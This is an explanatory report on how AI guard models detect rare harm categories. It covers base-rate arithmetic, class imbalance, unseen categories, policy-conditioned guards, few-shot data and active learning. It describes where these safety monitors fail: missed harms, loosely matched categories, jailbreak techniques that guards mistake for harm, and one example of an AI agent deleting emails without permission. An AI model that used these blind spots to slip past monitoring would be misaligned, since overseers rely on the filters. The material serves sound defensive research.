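# Detecting rare harm categories that safety classifiers almost never see in training

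## What makes a harm category rare, and why does rarity defeat a classifier?

A guard model is a program that judges whether the text people type into an AI system, or the text the system writes back, is harmful. Most current guard models are themselves language models, the kind of program behind chatbots, retrained for this task. Companies use them as filters, for example to stop a request for bomb-making instructions before it reaches the chatbot, or to hold back an answer that contains them. Developers have thousands of examples of everyday harms to train and test with, but almost none of rare harms, and for those the usual ways of training and testing a guard model start to fail.

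### From text to flag

Most guard models still follow the design that Meta described in *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023). The model receives a numbered list of harm categories with a plain description of each, an instruction to judge either the user's message or the assistant's reply, the conversation itself, and the format for the verdict. It then writes "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the codes of the violated categories. Newer guard models accept more kinds of input. The model in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) also takes an image and a policy written by the operator. It can write out its reasoning before the verdict, though this makes it slower.

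A taxonomy is the list of harm categories and their definitions. Llama Guard began with six categories, including criminal planning, sexual content, and suicide and self-harm. Llama Guard 3 has 14, according to Microsoft Azure's *Llama Guard 3 8B*. The field has no standard taxonomy. Singh and colleagues added "economic harm" to an existing one, AEGIS 2.0, because it did not explicitly cover harms such as predatory lending and market manipulation.

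Someone then has to label each example according to the definitions, and the guard model learns from those labels. Meta's in-house testers labeled 13,997 prompts and responses for the first Llama Guard. Using an existing guard model to do the labeling is cheaper. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues, 2026) used Llama Guard 3 to label about 97,000 prompts and trained much smaller classifiers on those labels.

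A language model assigns a probability to each word it might write next, and *TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026) turns the probability of the model's verdict into a score. If the model writes "unsafe" with probability 0.8, the score is 0.8; if it writes "safe" with probability 0.7, the score is 0.3. The classifier flags text that scores above a threshold. The small classifiers of Cruz Filho and colleagues score each of seven categories separately. Each category has its own threshold, 0.5 by default, which an operator can change without retraining. Lowering a threshold catches more harm but raises more false alarms.

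### Rare in what sense?

People use "rare" for at least three different situations, and a remedy for one can be useless for another.

A harm can be rare in real traffic. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found hateful threats in 0.017% of the user prompts they sampled at OpenAI. At that rate, ten thousand random prompts would contain about two on average. Developers can find more examples through targeted searches, but the harm remains just as rare in the traffic the finished classifier screens, so a large share of the prompts it flags can be false alarms.

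A harm can also be rare in the training data without being comparably rare in the world. The first Llama Guard dataset held 3,915 prompts about criminal planning and 89 about suicide and self-harm. The prompts came from an existing collection in which people had tried to provoke an assistant into bad behavior, so the counts reflect what those people thought of typing, not how often each harm occurs. Collecting the missing data can work very well in such cases. Chu and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3 caught only 56.4% of harmful prompts from Taiwan. Roughly 69% of the misses were phrased as mock questions, a form of internet slang that is common on Taiwanese forums but scarce in ordinary Chinese training text. After further training on 16,267 local examples, about 1,170 of them harmful, the same model caught 94.0%. The test prompts came from the same pool as the training prompts, which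 inflates the result somewhat, but the improvement is too large for that to explain all of it.

Finally, a harm can be absent from the taxonomy. OpenAI added emotional reliance, where a user becomes attached to a chatbot at the expense of other people or of obligations, to its standard safety tests only in October 2025, according to *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that when OpenAI ran the new test on its August model, the model passed 50.7% of the cases, compared with 97.6% for the October model. OpenAI had built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly, so a low first score was to be expected. Still, it had released the August model without a score for this harm. More labeling under the old taxonomy would not have helped, because it had no category for emotional reliance.

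Such gaps cause guard models to miss harmful content. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested several guard models on the same items from six public benchmarks. ShieldGemma, Google's guard model, has a policy that covers four types of harm, and it missed 50.2% of the harmful items.

### One table, six measures

Suppose a guard model screens 10,000 messages, of which 100 are truly harmful.

| | Truly harmful | Truly harmless | Total |
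|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 99 | 179 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,801 | 9,821 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful messages that the model flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Precision is the share of flags that are right, here 80 of 179, or 45%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless messages that the model flags, here 99 of 9,900, or 1%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall (twice their product divided by their sum), here 0.57. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two, so high recall alone does not produce a good F1.

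Plain accuracy is misleading on such a table. A program that never flags anything is right 99% of the time, which beats this guard model's 98.8%. Markov and colleagues had the same problem when they audited their human labelers. Labelers and auditors agreed on nearly everything because nearly everything was harmless, so the team switched to computing F1 for each category on small samples rich in suspected harm.

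The figures above are all for one threshold, but two other measures cover every threshold. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (ROC AUC) is the area under a plot of recall against the false positive rate as the threshold varies. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful message scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) uses a plot of precision against recall, and guessing gives a value equal to the prevalence, which is 0.01 in the table.

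The difference between ROC AUC and AUPRC matters a great deal for rare harms. If the table had a hundred times as many harmless messages of the same sort, recall would still be 80%, the false positive rate would still be 1%, and the ROC curve would not change. But the model would raise 9,900 false alarms instead of 99, and precision would drop from 45% to 0.8%. AUPRC would fall while ROC AUC stayed the same, so a guard model can have a high ROC AUC and still send its reviewers mostly harmless text.

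### The base-rate arithmetic

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives precision at any prevalence:

precision = (prevalence × recall) / (prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate)

If a harm occurs in 1 of every 10,000 messages, a million messages include 100 harmful ones. A guard model with 99% recall, better than any quoted so far, would flag 99 of them. The share of its flags that are correct then depends almost entirely on how many of the other 999,900 messages it flags by mistake.

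| False positive rate | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 9,999 | about 1% |
| 0.1% | 99 | about 1,000 | about 9% |
| 0.01% | 99 | about 100 | about 50% |

OpenAI makes the same comparison with medicine, noting that when a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Reaching 90% precision at this prevalence would require a false positive rate of about 1 in 91,000. At a false positive rate of 1%, raising recall from 80% to 99% lifts precision only from 0.8% to 1.0%.

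Measured false positive rates are far above the rate required in the bottom row. Cruz Filho and colleagues measured 4.8% for Llama Guard 3 on 600 harmless prompts, and Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Llama Guard* lists 2.8% and 12.6% on two public test sets. Those tests lean towards harmless prompts that look dangerous, so ordinary traffic should produce fewer false alarms, but it is hard to know how many fewer from tests of this size. The lowest rate in Chu and colleagues, 0.2%, is one false alarm among 532 harmless items, and establishing a rate of 0.01% would take tens of thousands of items.

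The formula also applies to real tools in neighboring fields. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares detectors of AI-generated images. If 1% of images are synthetic, a single detector reaches 57% precision and an ensemble of several reaches only 13%, because the ensemble's false positive rate is 9.4 times as high. *HALLMARK* (2026), which tests tools for spotting invented citations, points out that the tool with the highest ratio of recall to false positive rate has the best precision at any prevalence, but whether even that tool is good enough to use depends on the prevalence. With 2% of citations invented, the best independent checker reaches about 16% precision.

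False positives also appear to be a problem in content moderation. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), human annotators flagged 2.4% of a random set of posts, while Gemma 3 flagged 28.1% or 55.1%, depending on which examples the prompt contained. At 55.1%, its precision could be at most 4.4%, even if it caught every post the humans flagged. Gemini 3.5 flagged less than 6% of posts in every setting, so the problem varies by model.

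Prevalence can even change which moderator one should choose. Hu adds up the seriousness of both kinds of error, weighted by how often each can occur. When harmful content makes up 5% or less of the total and a miss is as bad as a false alarm, the best choice is OLMo-2-7B, a general-purpose model that misses 54% of harmful items and flags about 10% of harmless ones. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, the same formula favors switching the moderator off unless a miss is more than about 2,100 times as bad as a false alarm. Missing a suicide threat may well be that bad, but no benchmark score can settle whether it is.

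### Why training passes over the rare class

Rarity starts to cause problems during training, before a classifier is deployed. Training adjusts the classifier to reduce its total loss, which is the sum of penalties over all the training examples. The usual penalty, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave the correct label. Suppose that 1 of 10,000 training messages is harmful. A classifier that gives every message a 0.5 probability of being harmful has a total loss of about 6,930. If it instead gives every message a probability of 0.0001, without looking at the text, its total loss falls to about 10. This removes more than 99.8% of the loss, yet the classifier has learned nothing about harm except that it is rare. Developers also train on small batches of data, and with the batch size of 32 that Chu and colleagues used, a harmful message would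 appear about once in 300 batches.

The standard countermeasure is to give rare examples more weight. Cruz Filho and colleagues multiplied the penalty on each category's positives by the square root of the ratio of negatives to positives, capped at 12. Self-harm, their scarcest category, had about 1,300 examples and a weight of roughly eight. When they removed the weights, F1 on self-harm fell from 0.573 to 0.196. Recall over all harms fell from 48.7% to 26.0%, and false alarms also fell, because the classifier had shifted towards labelling everything safe. This was one training run on one very small network. The threshold also stayed at 0.5 throughout, so part of the drop may only reflect scores falling below it, which a lower threshold would fix.

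*TWGuard* reports a result that favors leaving the data unbalanced. Chu and colleagues trained one version on data with the natural share of harmful prompts, 7.18%, and another on a balanced mix. The balanced version had slightly higher recall, 96.2% against 94.0%, but a higher false positive rate, 0.9% against 0.2%. This is weak evidence against balancing, because the difference in false positive rates comes from five false alarms against one, the balanced training set was about a seventh of the size, and 7% is not rare in the sense of the table above. The two results are compatible if weighting mostly raises recall by allowing more false alarms, which is a worthwhile tradeoff on a balanced test but not when harmful prompts are 1 in 10,000.

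The number of examples doesn't fully explain differences in performance either. *Poly-Guard* (2025) found that F1 varies widely across harm categories and takes this as a sign that development has neglected some risks. That may be true of some, but one of the classifiers that Cruz Filho and colleagues trained scored 0.671 on self-harm, the category with the least data, and only 0.323 on illicit acts, which had more. They suspect that the category definitions caused the gap. Suicide has a fairly distinctive vocabulary, while "illicit acts" covers everything from fraud to drug offenses.

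A classifier trained on few examples may also learn the wrong features from them. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) describes how this happens. The classifier first finds a superficial feature that happens to fit most of the training examples. Once it fits them confidently, their loss flattens out and little pressure remains to learn the features that matter. It then memorises the examples that the superficial feature doesn't fit.

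Markov and colleagues found that their own moderation model sometimes relied on misleading features. It scored the phrase "all immigrants" on its own as hateful, possibly because 17 of the 21 training examples with that phrase were hateful. It also gave high hate scores to text containing a "#", probably because much of its hateful training material came from collections of tweets. To see how common such errors were, they removed words from training texts until the model's confidence dropped, which left about 16 characters out of an average of 722. About 97% of these remnants were unsafe terms, so the model had mostly learned the right features. The other 3% included stray punctuation and whole examples that the model seemed to have memorised. These percentages cover all categories together, and the model probably did worse on categories with few training examples.

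Weighting rare examples more heavily increases their influence on training, but it does not show the classifier which of their features matter. *GAFT* (2026) gives the example of robots that learn to avoid obstacles from a handful of collisions. The label records only that the robot crashed, so the classifier may associate the crash with the lighting or the background instead of the log in the robot's path.

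## Can a guard model recognise a harm it was never trained on?

A guard model can often tell that something is wrong with a message about an unfamiliar harm, but it is much worse at identifying the harm. Researchers test this by removing every training example labeled with a chosen harm category. They train one guard model on the remaining examples and an otherwise identical model on the full dataset, then give both the same test, which includes the removed category. The difference in their scores shows how much the removed examples helped. Because test examples of rare harms are scarce, a developer can remove a common category, such as violence, as a stand-in for a rare one.

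### Four hidden topics

In *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, Islam and Surdeanu (2026) tested LEG, a classifier about a hundredth the size of Llama Guard 3, on harms it was never trained on. LEG labels a prompt safe or unsafe and highlights the words that led to the verdict. The data came from WildGuardMix, a public dataset that labels unsafe prompts by risk topic. The researchers picked four topics at random, removed all four from training together, and scored LEG on each.

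| Hidden topic | F1 with full training | F1 with the topics removed |
|---|---|---|
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7% | 100.0% |
| Disinformation | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| Fraud and illegal activities | 89.9% | 88.9% |
| Copyright violations | 87.3% | 62.2% |

Three topics barely changed, and copyright fell by 25 points. Islam and Surdeanu describe the 62.2% as an accuracy that is "still reasonable" for an unseen topic, but their table gives it as an F1 score, which makes the result look better than it is. WildGuardMix assigns topics only to unsafe prompts, so the copyright test probably contains no harmless ones. If so, false alarms are impossible, precision is 100%, and an F1 of 62.2% means that LEG caught about 45% of the copyright prompts, compared with 77% after full training.

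### General signs of harm, or familiar neighbours?

Islam and Surdeanu conclude that LEG learns "higher-level semantic signals" that unsafe prompts share, rather than memorising each topic's vocabulary. Results on XSTest, a benchmark that includes harmless prompts with alarming words (such as how to kill a Python process), give this some support. The same version of LEG wrongly flagged only 5.6% of the harmless prompts, and a classifier that just looked for words like "kill" would have flagged far more. However, a plain classifier without the highlighting also flagged 5.6%, and LEG flagged 40% when trained on AEGIS 2.0 instead of WildGuardMix. So any general signal LEG learned seems to come from WildGuardMix and not from LEG's design.

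Most of the result could be explained more simply by the related topics that stayed in training. Training without disinformation still included a topic called "causing material harm by disseminating misinformation". Training without violence still included hate speech and toxic language, and training without fraud still included cyberattacks and private information. Copyright had no closely related topic. A request for the full text of a novel mentions no victim, weapon or deception, and looks much like any other request for text. Even with full training, LEG's F1 for highlighting the offending words in copyright prompts was 47.7%, compared with at least 67.6% for every other topic.

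Withholding a topic by its label may also leave some examples of it in the training data, because one prompt can involve several harms. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) relabeled conversations from nine safety datasets, including WildGuardMix, and found that 35% of the unsafe ones belonged to two or more categories. Some violent prompts may therefore have stayed in LEG's training data under another topic. LEG also builds on a pretrained language model, which had already learned from ordinary text about violence and fraud.

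The experiment covers four topics, and removing the violence examples from training raised the score for violence, so differences of about a point mean little. The copyright result is too large to dismiss this way. A guard model can probably catch an unseen harm that resembles the ones it knows, but LEG's average over four random topics is weak evidence about a harm that resembles none of them. A harder test would also remove similar harms from the training data.

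### "Unsafe" is the easier verdict

LEG's task was also easy, because it only had to classify a copyright prompt as unsafe, without identifying the type of harm. Operators often need to know the type, since a suicidal user should get help and someone asking for bomb-making instructions should get a refusal.

Mo and colleagues measured both abilities on the relabeled conversations, a benchmark they call GuardZoo. It has 32,460 items and 15 harm categories. Three language models labeled every item, and people settled the 12,327 on which the models disagreed. Without any training on GuardZoo, Alibaba's guard model Qwen3Guard-8B scored an F1 of 80.2% at telling safe from unsafe, but its macro F1 over the harm categories was only 26.6%. Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 for each category, so rare categories count as much as common ones. Llama Guard 3 scored 69.9% and 3.9% on the two measures,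 respectively.

The category scores somewhat overstate the problem. Without retraining, these models use their own taxonomies, which don't match GuardZoo's, so a sensible answer can count as wrong. After training on GuardZoo, Qwen3Guard-8B reached 91.3% and 70.5%. But an operator who adds a category to an existing guard model faces the same mismatch, and a high score for "unsafe" doesn't guarantee that the model will apply the new category correctly.

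### Giving the guard model a definition

One way to close this gap is to give the guard model the new definition as part of its input. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that an ordinary classifier is never given the safety policy itself. It infers the policy from labeled examples, so changing the policy means retraining the classifier. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models, which anyone can download, take a written policy along with the content to judge. They reason about how the policy applies and then give a verdict.

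The documentation of Triton AI, a service at the University of California San Diego, contains a short policy with one rule: "A request violates this policy if it asks for credentials or secret keys." The policy permits two answers, `{"violation": 0, "policy_category": null}` and `{"violation": 1, "policy_category": "secrets"}`. If a user asks an assistant to print the API key in its settings, the correct output is the second answer, because an API key is a credential. A question about how API keys work should produce the first. To screen for emotional reliance instead, an operator would replace the rule with a definition of that harm and change the category name. Operators don't have to write every policy themselves, since OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) introduced a set of ready-written policies for protecting teenagers.

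Llama Guard also receives its categories as text, but that alone doesn't make it good at following new ones. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) points out that Meta trained and evaluated each version within a single taxonomy. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) gives three results for gpt-oss-safeguard. The first column below shows the share of items a model got right under all of several policies at once. The other two show F1 scores on public test sets.

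| Model | Right on all policies | OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, the model it was built from | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| Safety Reasoner, OpenAI's internal version | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |

Training the model to apply policies raised its score by about 14 points on the hardest test. The 46.3% understates its accuracy on individual policies, because a mistake on any one policy makes the whole item wrong. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies. If there were ten and the errors were independent, 46.3% would correspond to about 93% accuracy on each policy. With five, it would be about 86%.

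The scores don't show how well gpt-oss-safeguard handles a new harm. OpenAI says reasoning helps the model generalise to newly written policies, but it does not report results separately for policies about harms that were absent from training. The two public test sets mostly cover familiar harms. OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, so defining a harm only partly makes up for a lack of labelled examples.

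Cost can also keep a large guard model from seeing a new harm. In some launches, OpenAI spent up to 16% of all its computing on safety reasoning. To save time and money, it uses small, fast classifiers to choose which messages Safety Reasoner checks. This works for areas such as biology and self-harm, where the classifiers have examples to learn from. For a new harm, they may never pass on the relevant messages, so Safety Reasoner would not check them, however well it can apply the definition.

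### Does it actually follow the definition?

A model could do fairly well on the tests above by ignoring most of the policy and flagging whatever looks generally unsafe. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) describes a test for image guards that rules this out. It pairs each image with two policies under which the correct answers differ, and a guard gets credit only if it answers both correctly. A guard that reacts to general signs of danger gives the same answer twice and fails every pair. The benchmark also has a separate part with policy definitions the guard did not see in training. Text guards need the same kind of test to distinguish the ability LEG showed from the ability to apply a new category.

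For text, *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this. It trained the smallest Qwen3Guard model on 1,000 safety cases, each rewritten in several forms, including a single prompt, a long conversation and the log of a software agent. On two benchmarks in which the verdict depends on a policy supplied with the item, F1 rose by 60.5 points (PolicyGuardBench) and 18.3 points (DynaBench). The rewriting changed the format of the cases much more than the harms in them, so much of the original failure was probably due to unfamiliar formats, which are easier to fix than unfamiliar harms.

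Pham and colleagues also found that confidence scores become unreliable on unfamiliar inputs. Every public guard model they tested had an average gap of more than 30 percentage points between its confidence and its accuracy on at least one of their three unfamiliar benchmarks. A 30-point gap could mean 95% confidence and 65% accuracy. Operators can't assume that a threshold they chose using familiar harms will work for a new harm.

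In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the computation needed to read the harm categories. GLiGuard's input lists each category's name and description after its own marker, followed by the text to judge. The network processes all of this at once, so its output at each marker depends on both the category's wording and the text. A small scoring layer turns each output into a probability, and GLiGuard reports the categories that reach 0.5. It takes about 26 milliseconds for a short text, compared with 426 for Qwen3Guard-8B. Its average F1 on five prompt benchmarks is 87.7%, close to the best competitor's 89.4%.

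An operator could in principle add a fifteenth category description to GLiGuard's 14, but Zaratiana and colleagues don't show that this works. They trained the model on those 14 categories and leave broader tests with other category lists to future work. During training they randomly omitted some categories, which prepares the model for a shorter list but not for a new category.

GLiGuard's mistakes are also a reason for caution. It flagged the fragment "Her email inbox." as a privacy violation and a question about asking someone on a date as sexual content, but passed a request for an advertisement persuading children to eat laundry detergent. These look like real errors, although some of its other apparent errors come from doubtful benchmark labels. If GLiGuard matches words to categories this loosely after training on those categories, a new category description could cause new false alarms.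 *SafeVision* (2025) takes a similar approach to images and supplements the definition with a few examples written as text, since harmful images are hard to obtain.

### A new specialist for each threat

Mo and colleagues accept that a new threat will require training and try to limit how much. Their system, RouteGuard, has a router and five specialist classifiers, called experts, which cover the safety of AI agents, cybersecurity, physical harm, non-violent misconduct and social risks such as hate speech. The router reads a conversation and lists the domains that may be involved. The expert for each listed domain returns the harm categories it finds there, or "none", and RouteGuard combines the answers. If the router lists no domain, RouteGuard labels the conversation safe without running any expert.

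When a new threat appears, developers train one new expert on labeled examples and leave the existing experts unchanged. They then update the router on a 20% sample of data from all domains. Continuing to train a single guard model on the new threat instead can make it worse at detecting old ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

To compare the two, Mo and colleagues introduced the five domains one after another. The single models got worse at naming harm categories as they moved to new domains, and RouteGuard held up better, though the paper shows this only in a chart. The setup also favored RouteGuard, because its router saw a 20% sample of the older data at every update and the single models did not. A single model given the same sample might have forgotten much less.

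When all the training data is available from the start, RouteGuard barely beats the best single model, with a macro F1 over the harm categories of 71.0% against 70.5%. On conversations from two sources that Mo and colleagues kept out of training, those scores fall to about 30% and 29%. Some of that fall may come from categories that hardly occur in the two sources, but RouteGuard's F1 still falls from 72.2% to 53.0% when every decision counts equally, whatever its category. The models had trained on these categories and only the text was new, which should be easier than recognising a new category.

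The separate experts do help with some harms. For agent safety, which includes an AI agent deleting emails without permission, the expert reached a macro F1 of 94.4%, against 80.6% for a single model of the same size. For non-violent misconduct, the expert was slightly worse than the single model. Agent safety is probably the domain least like the others, so this fits the copyright result that examples matter most for a harm that doesn't closely resemble any other.

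RouteGuard may be a poor choice until someone trains an expert for the new harm. Its developers teach each expert to answer "none" to harms outside its domain. If a new harm belongs to no domain, the router may call no expert, and any expert it does call should answer "none". Either way, RouteGuard labels the conversation safe. A classifier like LEG has a better chance because it only has to detect that something is wrong. Training the new expert also requires labeled examples. GuardZoo contains only 70 conversations whose sole harm is child abuse, and it is unclear whether that would be enough.

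### When a definition is not enough

Some harms fall under an existing definition, but the guard model misses them because it doesn't understand the request. *EXPGUARD* (Choi, Kim et al., 2026) gives the example "List methods to obscure high haircuts in asset evaluations". In finance, a haircut is a reduction in the value assigned to an asset to allow for its risk. The user wants to hide how risky the assets are, which any definition of fraud could cover, but only a reader who knows the term would recognise this. In a medical example, the user asks how to give a nutrient enema using intravenous solutions.

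Choi and colleagues built a guard model for such cases, ExpGuard, by collecting 2,646 technical terms from finance, medicine and law and having GPT-4o write harmful prompts around them. ExpGuard scored an F1 of 93.3% on their test prompts, compared with 84.4% for WildGuard, a general guard model, and 71.1% for Llama Guard 3. OpenAI's moderation service, an older kind of classifier, scored 0.5%.

Choi and colleagues also retrained ExpGuard without the specialist data, so that it saw no examples from three whole domains. F1 on prompts fell to 85.3%, about the same as WildGuard. General training therefore accounts for most of the score on specialist prompts, and specialist examples add another eight points. On the assistant's replies, removing the specialist data made almost no difference (92.7% against 92.0%), although WildGuard scored only 77.4%. ExpGuard's large lead on replies must therefore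 come mostly from something other than expert knowledge. Perhaps a reply that explains how to hide a haircut makes the deception obvious, or perhaps ExpGuard learned the style of the language models that wrote the replies.

Some general guard models may recognise jailbreak techniques, which are meant to get past safety measures, more readily than the harm in a prompt. When Choi and colleagues applied these techniques to specialist prompts, Llama Guard 3 and another guard model sometimes flagged more of them than of the originals. The researchers suspect that the models had missed the harm in the original prompts and were reacting to the jailbreak techniques.

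A definition written by a practitioner might help with some of these cases, since it could explain what a haircut is and why someone would want to hide one. A definition is harder to write when the line between normal and harmful practice is a matter of judgment. One prompt in the dataset asks how to question potential jurors to exclude those with diverse viewpoints. Lawyers routinely try to select favorable jurors. Choi and colleagues count the prompt as harmful because of its explicit aim, though another lawyer might disagree.

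ExpGuard's labels depend heavily on language models. Three models assigned the categories, and people with banking experience then checked the finance labels. Agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.89 for prompts. But the reviewers were checking existing labels, which tends to raise agreement, and no doctors or lawyers checked the other two domains. The procedure also discarded prompts that GPT-4o had written as harmful if the three models judged them harmless. ExpGuard's results therefore apply to specialist harms that large language models can already recognise, since any others would have been dropped from the data.

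## How can a handful of examples become a working classifier?

When a guard model misses a new harm, its developers may have only a few examples of it, perhaps a user's complaint and some prompts from in-house testers. Ordinary training takes hundreds or thousands of examples. Developers can reuse examples of harms they already cover, search user traffic for more examples of the new one, or have a language model write them. The best-documented experiments date from 2022 and 2023 and used models that are weak by current standards, but newer systems still build on the same ideas.

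### Borrowing from known categories

In *Improving Few-shot Generalization of Safety Classifiers via Data Augmented Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Balashankar, Ma and colleagues (2023) used only five examples of each new category. They drew these at random because developers rarely get to choose which violations they see first.

The researchers used two public datasets. One contains Wikipedia comments labeled with five categories: toxic, obscene, threat, insult and identity hate. The other, Social Chemistry 101, contains everyday actions that a classifier has to rate from bad to good on a five-point scale. These actions fall under five moral categories, such as harm and fairness. The researchers treated each category in turn as new and trained a classifier on the other four. The classifier was PaLM, a Google language model with 62 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

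They then searched the old training data for the 100 examples most similar to the five new ones, and trained on all 105. The simplest search compared the words in each pair of examples, ignoring very common words. One of the five examples for harm was about a man whose snoring keeps his wife awake, and the retrieved examples included one about a man who threatens his wife when he drinks.

If all 62 billion of PaLM's parameters were adjusted to fit 105 examples, the model would be likely to memorise them. The researchers therefore used prompt tuning, which leaves the language model unchanged and places a short series of trainable vectors in front of the text. These vectors work like a written instruction, except that training sets their values directly. For PaLM, the vectors contained about 50,000 adjustable numbers.

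| Training for the new category | Harm (Social Chemistry), F1 | Threats (Wikipedia), AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0% | 0.71 |
| Prompt tuning on 5 examples | 31.6% | 0.76 |
| Prompt tuning on 5 plus 100 random old examples | 31.5% | not tested |
| Retraining all of PaLM on 5 plus 100 similar old examples | 35.9% | 0.81 |
| Prompt tuning on 5 plus 100 similar old examples | 38.4% | 0.89 |

The borrowed examples account for most of the improvement, but only when they resemble the new ones. Adding 100 random examples did not improve harm detection. Adding 1,000 similar examples instead of 100 raised F1 only to 38.8%, still well below the 53.2% scored by a classifier with full training data for all five headings.

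Balashankar and colleagues also tested unfavorable sets of five examples. Under the harm heading, when the five examples were the ones closest to the old categories, F1 was 32.7%, less than two points above no training at all. The other four headings kept most of their gains, but the conclusion that the method performs equally well with unfavorable sets is too generous.

The experiment's "new" categories were also closely related to other labels in the data. The toxic and obscene labels have a correlation of 0.68, so training a classifier on one helps it detect the other. Threats have a correlation of only 0.12 to 0.16 with the other labels, but mainly because they are rare. The training data contains about 400 threats and 15,200 toxic comments among 159,000, so even if every threat were also toxic, the correlation between the two labels would be only about 0.15. The reported figure is 0.16,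 so almost every threat probably carried the toxic label too, and the method could draw on thousands of other toxic comments. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about harms that are not closely related to any other category, such as the copyright violations on which LEG performed poorly.

An AUC of about 0.9 is also less useful than it sounds when threats make up only about 0.25% of comments. If the scores of threats and of other comments follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that catches 80% of threats would also flag about 17% of other comments. Only about 1% of the flagged comments would be threats.

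Training is easier with a few hundred examples. Google's tutorial *Showcasing Agile Safety Classifiers with Gemma* (2024) adapts a small open model to detect hate speech and reaches an F1 of 0.80 with 200 examples and 0.84 with 800. But its code counts a comment as hateful if its hate rating is at or above the median, so at least half of the comments are positives, and a program that flagged every comment would reach an F1 of about 0.67.

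Newer systems often put the examples in the prompt and skip training. In 2023, Balashankar and colleagues found that adding five random examples to the prompt raised F1 on harm only from 31.0% to 31.9%. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Google Ads Content Moderation with RAG*, instead retrieve relevant examples for each ad and give them to a language model together with some reasoning. They report that Google can start enforcing against a new kind of violation within days. For images, *SafeVision* found that its guard model, given a written policy and four examples in text form, roughly matched general models such as GPT-4o on new categories, while other specialised image guards did much worse. *LiSA* (2026), meant for developers who receive only occasional user reports, organises those reports into reusable guidance for a guard model without changing the model itself.

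### Searching live traffic

Borrowed examples can't show what a new harm looks like in real use. Developers have to learn that from traffic, and random sampling is very slow. Markov and colleagues found self-harm in only 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled at OpenAI.

A 2022 moderation system used active learning, in which the current model helps choose the texts that people label next. The system first drew a large random sample of traffic, masked personal information, and scored every text with the latest model. It then selected texts for labeling in three parallel streams. The first picked texts at random, to keep some of the training data representative of real traffic. The second picked at random among texts that scored above a threshold for some category, since these were likely violations. The third picked texts with scores close to 0.5, where labels should improve the model most.

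The system then combined the streams and weighted each group of similar origin by the square root of its size, so that large groups would not crowd out small ones. A group 100 times as large as another got only 10 times the weight.

To test this, Markov and colleagues started with 6,000 labeled public examples and ran three rounds of training. In each round, the model scored 500,000 texts from OpenAI's traffic, and people labeled about 2,000 of them. The researchers selected the 2,000 by active learning in one version and at random in the other. The last two columns below show the reported shares as the number of examples one round would yield.

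| Category | Share of random picks | Share of active picks | Per 2,000 random labels | Per 2,000 active labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent or threatening hate | 0.03% | 0.67% | 0.6 | 13 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 1.8 | 37 |
| Graphic violence | 0.25% | 4.27% | 5 | 85 |

With random sampling, a round of 2,000 labels would more often than not contain no violent hate. Active learning found about 22 times as much. This figure is imprecise because random sampling found only about two such texts in three rounds (0.03%), but the other categories also showed gains of 10 to 21 times. AUPRC on real traffic also improved more with active learning in every category, by up to a factor of ten in the rare ones.

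The high-score and uncertainty streams find only harmful texts that the current model already gives at least a middling score. If a threat in unfamiliar slang scores 0.01, neither stream will select it, and retraining on the texts they did select may not raise its score. The random stream could select it, but at a rate of 0.03%, people would have to label about 3,300 random texts to find one example of violent hate of any kind.

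Silcock and Löwe (2026), in *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, tested whether classifiers that start with examples of one kind of hate speech learn to catch other kinds. They trained classifiers to find hate speech against religious groups, which made up 1.34% of a collection of social media comments. Each classifier started with 50 positives, all of them attacks on Muslims, and 50 other comments. Over ten rounds, a selection method chose 1,000 more comments for labeling. The finished classifier caught 2% of the hate speech against other religions with uncertainty sampling, 17% with random sampling, and 55% with discriminative active learning.

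Discriminative active learning chooses which comments people should label without using the classifier's predictions. It trains a second model to tell labeled comments from unlabeled ones, then selects the comments that this model most confidently identifies as unlabeled, which are the ones least like the training set. The method found 101 hateful comments, and 94 of them attacked religions missing from the starting set.

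The 2% figure probably overstates the blind spot. Uncertainty sampling found about 27 attacks on the missing religions, roughly three times as many as expected from random sampling. But the resulting classifier flagged very little hate speech of any kind, including only 10% of the attacks on Muslims, and it did equally badly when the starting set covered every religion. A lower threshold might have caught some of what it missed. Still, its recall for the missing religions was only a fifth of its recall for Muslims, whereas discriminative active learning had similar recall for both.

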